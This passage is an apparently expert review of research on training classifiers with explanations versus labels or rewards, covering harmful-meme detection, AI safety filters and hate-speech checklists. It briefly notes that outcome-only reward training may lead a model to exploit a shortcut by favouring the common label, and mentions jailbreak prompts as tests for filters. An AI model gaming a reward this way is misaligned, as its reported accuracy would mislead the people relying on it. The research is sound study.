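The gains from 1,000 examples did not last as the training sets grew. On language inference, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models less dependent on spurious correlations when data was scarce. With more data, explanations made all these models except BART-large more dependent on those correlations by several measures. T5 gave mixed results, and explanations hurt both T5 models on HANS at every training size. Plausibly, a few examples aren't enough for a model to learn which features matter, so explanations help. With 100,000 labels, the model needs that help less, but explanations still take up part of the training.

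The effort of writing explanations could instead go into labelling more data. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. Their classifiers had to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in, and specialists had highlighted the passages that supported the diagnosis. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 highlighted passages, each as a separate training example, or 96,679 more labelled reports.

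In the simpler of Metzner and colleagues' two models, the passages raised accuracy from 88.5 to 88.8 per cent and macro-F1 from 56.7 to 57.1. The extra reports raised them to 90.3 and 61.1. The passages helped the second model more, raising macro-F1 from 59.7 to 61.7, but the extra reports raised it to 62.5. When they instead added only a few hundred passages for ten common cancers, overall performance generally fell.

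This comparison matches the number of added examples but not the effort needed to produce them. A passage averages 14 words and a report almost 600, so the extra reports contain far more text. But a specialist who is already reading a report to label it can highlight a passage with little extra work, and Metzner and colleagues agree that doing both at once gives the most benefit for the effort. The study is also only indirect evidence about transfer, because the test reports came from the same three cancer registries as the training reports and the classifiers never wrote explanations. Still, Ross and colleagues and Shi and colleagues have no equivalent control, so some of their gains might have taken less effort to get with more labels.

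Training on human highlights has a clearer effect on a classifier's explanations than on its accuracy. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers on these highlights, then used standard tools to find the words behind each prediction. The training brought those words closer to what people would highlight, with little or no loss of accuracy. That can make a classifier easier to trust, but it isn't evidence that the classifier will work on new data.

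### Nineteen new datasets, but no label-only control

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested transfer much more broadly in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They trained T5-Large and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to write a label and then an explanation. The training examples came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. They used either up to 128 examples per class or the full dataset, and compared several ways of selecting the examples. They tested the resulting 704 models on 19 other datasets: nine for language inference, six for fact-checking and four on whether a machine-written summary is true to its source.

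Training on a few examples often worked about as well as training on the full dataset. One of the two best models overall was OLMo trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per class, which had an average macro-F1 of 63.2 on the new datasets. But on four of the 19 datasets, it was no more accurate than a model that always gives the most common label.

The choice of source dataset affected performance on new data more than the method of selecting examples did, and in-domain scores poorly predicted which source would work better. After training on e-SNLI, OLMo had a macro-F1 of 86.0 on held-out e-SNLI examples but only 53.6 on nine new datasets with three labels. After training on e-FEVER, it scored 69.2 on the e-FEVER test set and 59.3 on the same nine datasets. The e-FEVER model also scored 84.6 on e-SNLI, almost as high as the model trained on e-SNLI.

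Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each explanation justified the correct label, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". Three workers judged each of 1,560 explanations, which 13 models produced for three of the new datasets. The average score was 0.62, but it covers only cases in which the model's verdict was right. To score explanations for all 19 datasets, Yang and colleagues used a model trained on human judgements of explanations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the workers' scores, which was the best of four automatic methods but far too low for it to replace human judges.

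Models with more accurate verdicts tended to have better explanations by this measure, partly because the scorer always receives the correct label, so an explanation that argues for a wrong verdict is likely to get a low score. But training on e-FEVER usually gave better verdicts, measured by macro-F1, while training on e-SNLI usually gave better explanations. An exception was OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI, which sometimes produced incoherent text. It explained one correct verdict about the band Guns N' Roses with "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

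Yang and colleagues trained none of the 704 models on labels alone, so their study can show that models trained on explanations transfer to new data to some degree, but not that the explanations are the cause. T5 gives particular reason for doubt, because its developers had already trained it on four labelled datasets of language inference and related tasks, and its scores on new data barely changed as Yang and colleagues gave it more examples. A few explanations may only have prompted it to use what it had learned from those labels.

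### Conditions for a benefit

Explanations need to match their examples. In most of the models that Ross and colleagues tested, they also needed to argue for the right answer. Filtering explanations more finely for quality has helped classification less. Metzner and colleagues got inconsistent results when they removed passages that weren't enough for a model to reproduce its original prediction. Yang and colleagues filtered out explanations that an automatic scorer rated poorly, which improved the explanations their models wrote but only slightly affected label accuracy.

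The evidence on model size seems contradictory. Ross and colleagues found that larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family, but in the left-out-task experiment the gain fell from 8.1 points to 1.1 as the models grew. The training format may explain the difference. Ross and colleagues put the label and the explanation in one target. When Shi and colleagues did the same, the loss compared with label-only training shrank from 5.3 points in the smallest model to 1.5 in the largest, so size helped there too. With Align, which protects the label, small models had the most room to improve because label-only training left them furthest behind. All these models are small or old by current standards, so neither trend reliably predicts what a much stronger model would do.

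Training on more varied tasks probably improves at least the quality of explanations. Shi and colleagues asked people to compare rationales from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one trained only on the kind of task in the test and the other on every kind except that one. People judged the second version's rationales better. Both versions received the correct answer first, so the comparison tested how well they explained answers, not how well they chose them. None of these studies tested how the number of training tasks affects verdicts while holding everything else fixed. A meme classifier trained on a single dataset also sees much less variety than a model trained on ten kinds of task.

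The last condition is whether the model has to write its rationale before deciding. In both Ross and colleagues' and Shi and colleagues' experiments, the models that improved on new data gave the label first or gave only the label. Training on explanations had changed these models, but they wrote no reasoning before the label. The gains are therefore evidence that explanations are useful training material, not that reasoning carries over to new data. Saha and colleagues have their meme classifiers write the rationale first, and rationale SFT does badly in that setup.

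Shi and colleagues compared the two procedures on tasks the models had trained on. When Align-trained models wrote a rationale before the label, their average score fell by 11.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.7 at 32 billion. Annotators examined cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model was right without a rationale and wrong with one. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. In one example, a man says his company finishes at 4:30 on Thursdays and 5:00 on other days, and that he isn't sure about weekend overtime. Asked when he finishes on Saturdays, the model correctly answered "uncertain" when it replied at once, but when it reasoned first, it took "other days" to include Saturday and answered 5:00.

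Before this training, writing a rationale first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.2 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 1.8. Training raised both models' scores with and without a rationale, but it raised them more when the models answered immediately.

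## What happened when both were tried on harmful memes?

In those experiments, the models that gained from explanations gave the label first or gave only the label. Researchers working on harmful memes have instead asked models to reason before deciding, and have trained them on explanations and on rewards. Saha and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained one base model on the same memes with label-only SFT, rationale SFT and two kinds of reward training.

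The study compared all four methods only on the datasets the models had trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, it compared reward training with label-only SFT but left out rationale SFT, so it can't show whether rationale SFT or reward training transfers better. It does show that rationale SFT can do very badly even on familiar data, and that rewards added little over label-only SFT on unfamiliar data.

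### Building MuPHI

MuPHI's memes are artificial, and how Saha and colleagues made them affects what a high score means. They began with 1,400 pairs of image descriptions and captions from MPUP, an existing set of prompts. A language model removed 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, and an image generator drew the rest, with the caption on a sign in the scene. Much of the lettering was illegible or misspelt, so they generated the pictures again without words and laid the captions over them. Two annotators then checked every item and sent back those with poor pictures, ambiguous combinations or harm that only some cultures would recognise. Many others were left out because they were too explicit. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, has 623 harmful memes, which cover hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud.

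For most of the 971 benign memes, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures) suggested phrases to suit a scene, and annotators chose one. The instructions asked for uplifting phrases of under eight words. If the scene contained something illegal or dangerous, the phrase had to condemn it or put it in a lawful setting. Some harmful memes therefore share a picture with a benign one.

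This procedure may have left a clue in the captions, because a model wrote the benign ones on request and the harmful ones came from elsewhere. In the first version, Saha and colleagues gave two models the captions alone, without training them on memes. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, had a macro-F1 of 67.7 with captions alone and 49.1 when it also saw the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.5 and 47.6. Random guessing would score about 50, so LLaVA could tell many harmful captions from benign ones, even though the harm should lie only in the combination of caption and picture. A model trained on MuPHI's labels might learn to do this much more reliably. Part of a high score on MuPHI could then come from recognizing the style of the captions, which would not help on any other dataset.

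The test set is also small, with 96 memes (48 benign and 12 from each harm category), so each meme is worth about one percentage point.

In the first version, GPT-5-mini compared the silver rationales with gold ones and gave the silver ones average scores between 8.7 and 9.6 out of 10 in every category. Low quality is therefore unlikely to explain what happened to the model that copied them. Hindsight still might, because a grader that compares finished texts wouldn't notice it.

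### Labels first, then rewards

Saha and colleagues call their reward-training method CHIL, for Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning. It starts with a warm-up of label-only SFT.

GRPO then trains that model further. The prompt for this stage requires three sections: a description of the picture and the caption, an inference about what they mean together, and a verdict. An answer that lacks a section or a readable verdict gets a penalty and no further score, so the model can't go back to giving a bare label. Otherwise, the reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Unlike outcome-only GRPO, CHIL adds a further reward when a separate language model judges that the written reasoning connects the picture with the caption.

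CHIL never trains the model to copy explanations. In this respect, it allows a cleaner comparison with rationale SFT than the recipe Kmainasi and colleagues use, which trains the model first to copy explanations and then with rewards.

The comparison with label-only SFT is harder to interpret because the label-only model answers with a single token, while the others write their reasoning before they decide. If rationale SFT does worse than label-only SFT, the cause could be what the model trained on or the step of writing out reasoning before answering, which lowered the scores of trained models in experiments by Shi and colleagues.

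Saha and colleagues ran CHIL on three small open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They tried rationale SFT only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Copying explanations lowered accuracy on familiar memes

The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The first row shows the model with no meme training, prompted to think step by step.

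| Training | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| Label-only SFT | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Rationale SFT | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| CHIL | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

On MuPHI, rationale SFT scored 11.6 points below label-only SFT, a difference of about eleven of the 96 test memes. The gap on Harm-P was almost the same. On Hateful Memes, rationale SFT scored slightly higher than label-only SFT.

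After training on explanations, the model scored 38.3 on Harm-C, which is worse than it did with no meme training, even though it had just trained on correctly labelled memes from the same source. A classifier that always answered "harmless" would score about 40, and one that tossed a coin would score about 49. To score below both, a model has to lean heavily towards one answer or be wrong in some systematic way.

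Dilution would produce this pattern, which Shi and colleagues also saw in text. But hindsight could explain the meme results equally well, because Saha and colleagues made the rationales for the other three datasets with the label in view, as they had for MuPHI. They didn't try giving the verdict its own loss, the remedy that worked for Shi and colleagues.

The size of the gaps is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for label-only SFT. The table above shows 90.0 on MuPHI, 74.2 on Harm-C and 66.0 on Harm-P, but Saha and colleagues give 88.4, 78.0 and 74.5 in their discussion of the same experiment. The second set widens the gap on Harm-P from 11.7 points to 20.2. Label-only SFT scores highest on all three datasets with either set, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

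Both kinds of reward training beat rationale SFT on all four datasets, but results against label-only SFT were mixed. Outcome-only GRPO was 17.5 points better than label-only SFT on Hateful Memes and 5.8 better on MuPHI, but 4.5 points worse on Harm-P and 19.2 worse on Harm-C. Harm-C has the most imbalanced labels of the four, and an outcome reward rewards a model for favouring the common answer, so the gap there could come from a shortcut like the kind Deng and colleagues saw with faulty programs. It could also come from one bad run, because the table gives only one figure for each combination.

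CHIL scored highest on every dataset. It beat outcome-only GRPO by 22 points on Harm-C and 6.2 on Harm-P, but by only about one test meme on MuPHI. Most of the evidence that CHIL's extra reward improves accuracy on familiar data therefore comes from Harm-C.

### The form of an explanation without the inference

The model trained with rationale SFT interpreted the printer meme as a message of "financial empowerment". Its output had all three sections in the right order, but the inference section included the suggestion that "the user can print out money".

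That argument is missing only one step, which is that printing your own banknotes is a crime. Instead, the model read the meme as a kind of financial advice, which a viewer might find "positive and encouraging".

The example fits Saha and colleagues' view that the model had learned only a template, since it contains everything the template calls for. It also fits a model that was biased towards "benign" from the start and generated an inference to match. Only an experiment that altered the text and checked whether the verdict changed could distinguish these two explanations.

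In the first version of the paper, a model judge compared explanations of MuPHI's test memes with the gold rationales and scored them out of 3. For identifying why a meme was harmful or benign, the rationale-SFT model averaged 2.13. The label-only model, when asked to explain itself, averaged 2.29, and the model with no meme training averaged 2.24. For connecting the picture with the words, the scores were 2.53, 2.67 and 2.55, in the same order. These differences are small, and the judge may have been inconsistent, but it's surprising that the model trained on a large set of explanations scored no higher than the one trained only on labels.

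Training on rationales did not always produce the worst explanation. One MuPHI meme shows the cooling towers of a nuclear power station with the words "unleash the energy". It is labeled "harmful", which many people would dispute, and the gold rationale is that it promotes nuclear power without mentioning the risks. The rationale-SFT model gave almost the same reason. The reward-trained model from the first version also labeled the meme harmful, but its reason was that viewers might release nuclear energy without following safety protocols, which is an implausible effect of a meme. If the aim is to match the annotators' reasoning, the rationale-SFT model's explanation is better here.

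Fraud memes were also hard for the reward-trained model to recognise. In the first version, it recognised every harmful test meme in the other three categories but missed some fraud memes, the category that includes the printer meme. But most of its errors were benign memes that it labelled harmful.

### What carried over to other datasets

To test transfer, Saha and colleagues trained each of the three base models on each of the four datasets and tested it on the other three, for a total of 36 tests. They compared CHIL with its starting point, the model after its label-only warm-up.

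Label-only SFT is a reasonable baseline. ProCap and RGCL, two older meme detectors, averaged between 31.7 and 55.3 on new datasets, depending on which one they had trained on. Label-only SFT averaged between 59.6 and 64.2. (An average across new datasets also depends on how hard they are. After label-only SFT on Hateful Memes, a model scored 62.1 on that dataset and 74.8 on MuPHI, which is simply easier.)

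CHIL's results depend heavily on the training data:

| Trained on | Tests in which CHIL beat label-only SFT | Average change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 9 of 9 | +2.7 |
| Harm-C | 9 of 9 | +3.0 |
| Harm-P | 9 of 9 | +1.9 |
| Hateful Memes | 2 of 9 | −4.9 |

CHIL gained 2.5 points on average over the 27 tests in the first three rows. This is the study's main result, and it excludes Hateful Memes. The average gain over all 36 tests is about 0.7 points.

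In the paper's abstract, Saha and colleagues write that CHIL improves 81 per cent of transfer tests by an average of 2.5 points. The percentage is 29 out of 36 tests. The 36 include Hateful Memes, but the average covers only the 29 that CHIL improved.

They also ran a paired t-test, which compares the average gain with how much the gains vary. On the 27 tests, t was 5.26, far more than chance would normally produce. Adding the nine Hateful Memes results lowers t to about 0.85, which chance would produce quite often. Neither figure is fully reliable, because the test assumes the results are independent, but each trained model supplies three of them. The claim that CHIL improves transfer therefore depends on having a good reason to exclude Hateful Memes.

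Some of the gains are also tiny. When the models trained on Harm-C, most of the improvement came from two tests on Harm-P, where Qwen3-VL gained 7.3 points and InternVL3 gained 11.8. The other seven gains average 1.1 points, and the smallest is 0.1. InternVL3's 11.8-point gain took it from 44.6, below random guessing, to 56.4, not far above it.

One result elsewhere in the paper conflicts with the 27 wins out of 27. In a separate comparison, InternVL3 trained on MuPHI averaged 57.7 on the new datasets after label-only SFT and 53.9 after CHIL. It can't have fallen on average if it improved on all three. (Outcome-only GRPO transferred about as well as CHIL in that comparison, so the transfer gains may owe little to the reasoning reward.)

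Even where CHIL helped, most of what the model learned did not carry over to other datasets. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.4 on MuPHI, the training dataset, after label-only SFT and averaged 59.0 on the other datasets. After CHIL, it scored 96.9 and 62.7, so the gap grew from 29 points to 34. With an average in the low sixties on other datasets, the classifier still could not be used safely on unfamiliar memes.

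### Why did Hateful Memes go the other way?

Training on Hateful Memes gave CHIL its largest in-domain gains, 8.9 points on average, and its only average loss on new data. Saha and colleagues suggest that the dataset's labels caused the loss. They cite a 2021 report by Kiela and colleagues on the competition built around the dataset, and *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (Roy Ka-Wei Lee and colleagues, 2021), which documented disagreement among annotators and inconsistent labels. Training a model to reason towards flawed labels might reinforce their flaws.

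*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. They combined five meme datasets and relabelled everything under one definition of harm, with experts reviewing the results. This changed 36.2 per cent of the labels from Hateful Memes. But it also changed 36.5 per cent of the labels from HarMeme, the source of Harm-C, and CHIL transferred well from Harm-C in all nine tests. This suggests that disagreement over labels is not enough on its own to spoil transfer.

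These percentages reflect a difference in definitions as well as mistakes. Gu and colleagues used a definition that covers vulgar and insulting content, so even a perfectly consistent label from Hateful Memes could change under it.

That suggests the narrow definition of hate in Hateful Memes better explains the numbers. Three of MuPHI's four harm categories fall outside that definition. A model that learned it well would label a joke about counterfeiting harmless, which would be scored as an error on MuPHI.

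If this is what happened, the losses should be largest on MuPHI, and they are. When models trained on Hateful Memes went from label-only SFT to CHIL, they lost an average of 10.1 points on MuPHI, compared with 2.4 on Harm-C and 2.2 on Harm-P. The model that learned Hateful Memes best should also have lost the most on the new datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 18.1 points on Hateful Memes and lost 9.7 on the new datasets, both far more than the other two models. Its MuPHI score fell from 66.5 to 49.6, about the level of random guessing.

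Noisy labels explain the in-domain results less well. All three models improved on held-out memes from the same dataset, which would have been hard if the labels were mostly inconsistent. The models must have learned something that holds across Hateful Memes but not beyond it. That could be a narrow definition of hate or a habit that the annotators shared.

With only three models, this is suggestive at best. An easy check would be to count, by type of harm, the MuPHI memes that the models got wrong after CHIL. If the definition is the cause, most of the new errors should be memes involving fraud, violence or pornography that the models labelled benign, and accuracy on hate speech should hardly drop.

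A third possibility comes from a remark in the first version of the paper. Many memes in Hateful Memes depend on references to old television programmes and other popular culture. A model that doesn't know the reference has to guess, and training would reinforce its lucky guesses. This would damage its reasoning, but it's hard to see why it would raise the in-domain score so much.

The definition of harm matters for the gains as well as the losses. MuPHI, Harm-C and Harm-P all define harm fairly broadly. When CHIL improves transfer among them, macro-F1 could be rising because the model reasons better or because it has learned an idea of harm that the three datasets happen to share.

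### Training longer on the same memes

Saha and colleagues also varied the amount of reward training. When they repeated each MuPHI meme five times, the in-domain score fell by 2.1 points, or about two test memes, and the score on new datasets rose by 1.3. Repeating examples usually has the opposite effect, because the model fits them more closely and does worse on others.

Their explanation is that the label-only warm-up teaches the model habits that work only on the dataset used for the warm-up. Most of these habits survive a short period of reward training, but a longer period replaces them with rules that work more widely, although the model then does slightly worse on the original dataset.

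The 1.3-point gain is too small to support the idea. In a related experiment, repeated runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

They then kept the amount of training fixed and replaced some of the repeated MuPHI memes with examples from Hateful Memes. The model averaged 63.0 on new datasets, compared with 63.2 when trained on MuPHI alone. Adding real memes from a second source therefore made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the labels in Hateful Memes are bad enough to ruin a model's reasoning. The result is what you would expect if the narrow definition caused the earlier losses, because the MuPHI memes in the mixture would have shown the model that fraud and violence count as harmful.

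All of these results come from models that had label-only SFT and then further training with rewards. Saha and colleagues did not give another model the same amount of extra training on labels, so some of CHIL's 2.5 points could come from longer training rather than from the rewards.

### Rationale SFT on new memes

A method that does badly on familiar memes won't necessarily do worse on new ones, so in-domain scores can't fill the gap in the study. In CHIL's own results, the dataset that produced the largest in-domain gains also produced the worst transfer. Yang and colleagues likewise found that in-domain scores were a poor guide to which source dataset would transfer better. A rationale-SFT model that scores 78.4 on MuPHI might lose another 30 points on another dataset, or it might lose very little, particularly if part of the 90.0 for label-only SFT came from recognising how MuPHI's benign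 captions sound.

Other work on memes doesn't provide the missing comparison. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one meme dataset did not consistently improve results on others over a model with no fine-tuning. SFT looks better in the study by Saha and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a plain prompt and no training averaged about 44 on the three datasets other than MuPHI, and label-only SFT on MuPHI raised that to 59. But 44 is below random guessing, so almost any training that taught the model to use both labels sensibly would have helped. Training has less room to improve a stronger model or one given a better prompt.

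Outside memes, rationale SFT has done better than labels on new data. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a Mistral language model learned to rate texts for qualities such as naturalness, either from labels alone or from labels with explanations. After a single pass through the training data, the version trained with explanations did better at rating naturalness on unfamiliar datasets in every combination except one. Results for comprehensiveness and staying on topic were similar, with a few more exceptions. So the meme results don't mean that copying explanations always hurts. Judging whether a text sounds natural may require less inference than working out how a picture changes a caption's meaning, so a model may not miss much by copying explanations of naturalness.

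Testing transfer between meme datasets directly would require no new training. Saha and colleagues already have a rationale-SFT model for each of their four datasets, so running each one on the other three test sets would give 12 transfer results. Also running each model with only a label as its answer would show how much of the drop in performance comes from writing the rationale before the label. A fairer test would add a version trained with a separate loss for the label, and another trained on rationales written without seeing the label. If either version matched CHIL on new memes, the problem would be how Saha and colleagues taught the explanations, rather than learning by copying explanations in general.

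## Do safety filters, fact-checkers and automated judges show the same pattern?

Rationale SFT did worse than label-only SFT on three of four familiar harmful-meme datasets, and Saha and colleagues did not test it on unfamiliar ones. Studies of text classifiers provide some of the missing evidence, but their results are mixed. Training on copied explanations helped one safety filter apply rules it had never seen, but GRPO then made the filter slightly worse. In fact-checking, reward training has mostly beaten SFT on new claims, though in one experiment a plain form of GRPO raised accuracy on familiar claims and lowered it on new ones.

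### Safety filters before and after rewards

A safety filter checks whether a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, breaks a policy. It labels the text "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category such as drug crimes or defamation. The rationale explains which rule the text breaks and how.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, trained one version of a filter with SFT on 2 million examples and another with SFT followed by GRPO on the same examples. The SFT targets put the category before the explanation. Lin and colleagues tested each version twice, once giving its verdict immediately and once writing its explanation first. The table gives F1 scores for eight groups of benchmarks.

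| Benchmarks | SFT, verdict first | SFT, reasoning first | SFT + GRPO, verdict first | SFT + GRPO, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Attack prompts | 93.7 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| Attack responses | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
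| Safe-completion prompts | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 |

After SFT alone, putting the reasoning before the verdict lowered the score in all eight groups, by 1.4 points on average. After GRPO, it raised the score in six of the eight, by 0.5 points on average. GRPO improved the reasoning-first scores by 2.2 points on average and the verdict-first scores by only 0.4.

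This resembles the meme result, but practice with the output order could explain it more simply. SFT had only taught the model to give its verdict first, so the reasoning-first test required an order it had never practised. GRPO gave it that practice if the rollouts put the explanation first. A fair control would be SFT on the same explanations with the label at the end, but Lin and colleagues don't report one. GRPO also gave the model extra training on the same data.

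Hindsight is a less likely cause here than in the meme study, because the models that wrote the explanations mostly chose the labels themselves. Lucky guesses should also matter less. The reward gave half a point for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict and half for the right category out of 28 categories of harm, so a rollout that guesses "unsafe" without understanding the text usually earns only half the reward.

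These results don't clearly show whether reasoning carries over to new data. Lin and colleagues built their training data from many public safety benchmarks and did not separate familiar test sets from unfamiliar ones. They released the SFT version because a filter has to be fast and GRPO barely helped when the model answered immediately.

They did test unfamiliar rules. For part of the training data, a language model invented new policies, some of which reversed the original verdict on a text, so the filter had to read the policy to get the answer right. On a benchmark of e-commerce rules that appeared only in the prompt, the released filter had an F1 of 0.91 without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B, the general model it started from, scored 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.92 when it reasoned first. On a second benchmark, which widened or narrowed existing categories, the three scores were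 0.75, 0.07 and 0.71. SFT on varied rules was therefore worth about as much as letting the original model think. (Lin and colleagues made both benchmarks themselves.)

### Copied explanations that helped with unfamiliar rules

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, provide the clearest case of rationale SFT working. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to explain the labels in a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. They showed it the correct labels but told it not to mention them. They filtered out explanations that leaked the label or were repetitive or rambling, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the labels alone or the explanations followed by the labels.

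The model trained on explanations scored about half a point of F1 higher than the label-only model on WildGuardMix's own test data. On seven tests from other datasets, it averaged 84.3, against 83.4 for the label-only model. Dilution and hindsight would both lead us to expect worse results, because the explanations average about 300 tokens, twice the length of MuPHI's, and their writer knew the answer.

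That gain was uneven. The model trained on explanations did much better on two of the seven tests (79.3 against 72.4 on OpenAI's moderation data, and 93.8 against 87.9 on XSTest), slightly better on one and worse on four. With Gemma-3-4B as the base model, training on explanations improved the score on five of the seven tests and raised the average from 80.5 to 83.3.

Explanations also helped on CoSA, a benchmark in which the policy depends on the setting and can contradict the training data. For example, a game company might allow slurs that an ordinary filter would block. Label-only SFT scored 81.8 on CoSA, no better than the untrained model's 82.2, while the model trained on explanations scored 88.2. Repeated runs of that model had a standard deviation of 2.0, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. On DynaGuard, whose policies overlap more with the training data, the gain was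 only half a point. Gemma gained only 1.9 points on CoSA and lost 1.4 on DynaGuard.

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a version of the Llama filter with explanations for half the examples and only labels for the other half, so that it could answer with or without reasoning first. On the seven tests from other datasets, it averaged 85.4 without reasoning and 85.2 with it. The label-only model averaged 83.4, so the benefit came from training on explanations, not from writing them during the test. Shi and colleagues found much the same with Align. On CoSA, though, the score was 83.2 without reasoning and 86.5 with it. That makes sense, because a filter can't have learned in advance how to apply a rule that first appears in the prompt.

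Shortening the explanations to one sentence, about 15 tokens, did not help. The model did as well on the ordinary benchmarks as it did with full explanations, but it scored only 83.7 on CoSA. This suggests that dilution was not the main problem.

Copying may have worked here and not on memes because of the learning rate. Sreedhar and colleagues set it to one millionth, a value more typical of reward training, and Joshi and colleagues found that gentle settings prevent much of the damage that SFT does to old skills. Filtering out label leaks may also have helped, and judging a written request may take less inference than judging a meme. No experiment has separated these explanations.

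The study is best known for showing that a filter needs little data. Training on 5,000 examples with explanations gave an overall F1 of 84.2, compared with 84.1 for the full dataset. Even 500 examples gave 82.8, but only because the model went through them 50 times. With the usual five passes, 500 examples gave an average of 74.6. Fifty passes over 500 examples and five passes over 5,000 both amount to training on 25,000 examples, counting repeats, so much of the apparent benefit of more data came from more training. Sreedhar and colleagues compared these small sets only with a label-only model trained on the full dataset, and a label-only model trained on 5,000 examples might have done well too.

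### Why GRPO did not help that filter

Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO with a range of learning rates, sampling temperatures, drift penalties and group sizes. Every model trained this way did worse than its counterpart trained on explanations. The best attempt started from a filter already trained on 5,000 explanations and continued with difficult examples. It gained one point on one test, lost one or two on each of the others, and ended 1.1 points lower overall. Reward-trained filters also tended to miss more harmful content. Another round of SFT with extra copies of the difficult examples added about half a point.

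Part of the reason is probably that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. When Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four answers to each training example, the filter got all four right on 85 per cent of the examples. They removed these examples for the best attempt, but that left a small set of borderline cases, where labels are most likely to be wrong.

The results of the two GRPO experiments may differ because SFT had already taught the filters different things. SFT had not trained Lin and colleagues' filter to reason before giving its verdict, and GRPO improved that reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues' filter had already learned this skill from a much stronger model, which left less for GRPO to improve.

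### Other claims about unseen threats

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) skipped training on written explanations. They trained a filter with GRPO from the start, rewarding only the correct verdict and the required format. The prompt lists the policies in force, and a user can add one later. Their example is the question "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?", which a filter trained only on violence and weapons would probably pass as safe. A filter given a new copyright policy could catch it.

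Zheng and colleagues report that RSafe beats existing filters on new categories of harm and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement comes from the training method, because the filters also differ from RSafe in their data and base models. When the prompt states the new policy, some of the improvement may come from that statement.

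*GuardReasoner* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its filters first learn from 127,000 examples with written reasoning, then learn to prefer the better of two answers to difficult examples. The largest filter has an F1 of 89.0 on WildGuardMix, but *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) points out that GuardReasoner's training data included examples from WildGuardMix. The score is therefore not evidence of transfer.

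Their own experiment measures transfer more carefully, by training a separate filter on each of three safety datasets and testing every filter on all three. Each test set is new to two of the three filters, so differences in difficulty between the datasets cancel out. One group of filters, called ARBITER, writes an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and then a verdict. Even with both arguments written out, their average F1 fell about ten points, from 86.2 on familiar data to 76.4 on unfamiliar data.

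Islam and colleagues then trained a second group of filters, called LR-Guard, to imitate ARBITER's internal states without writing the arguments. They averaged 86.9 on familiar data and 76.3 on unfamiliar data. Writing out the arguments had not improved transfer. Replacing the internal states with those from an example with the opposite label generally made the filter less confident in the right answer, which shows that the states affected the verdict. LR-Guard filters can also write out their reasoning on request, but only after they have decided.

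### Hate speech: a checklist in place of an explanation

A classifier can also reason by answering a fixed list of questions. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) asked a language model ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, whether it uses a slur, and whether the speaker is endorsing the message or quoting it. A small decision tree, trained on the dataset's labels, then uses the ten answers to decide whether the post is hate speech, so the language model never has to. The language model writes a short justification before each answer but isn't trained to do so.

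Girón and colleagues compared this with label-only SFT, using eight language models and three training datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC doesn't depend on the classifier's cutoff for calling a post hateful, so a dataset with a stricter threshold for hate does not automatically lower the score.

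On familiar data, label-only SFT did far better than the checklist, with an average AUC of 0.92 against 0.82. On unfamiliar datasets, the gap narrowed to 0.85 against 0.83, and the checklist did better in 8 of the 24 comparisons. Five of those were with models trained on HateXplain, three with Stormfront, and none with Measuring Hate Speech, out of eight comparisons for each. Measuring Hate Speech is the largest of the three training sets and defines hate broadly, so a model may learn from its labels most of what the checklist would add. The narrow definition in Hateful Memes seemed to cause the reverse problem.

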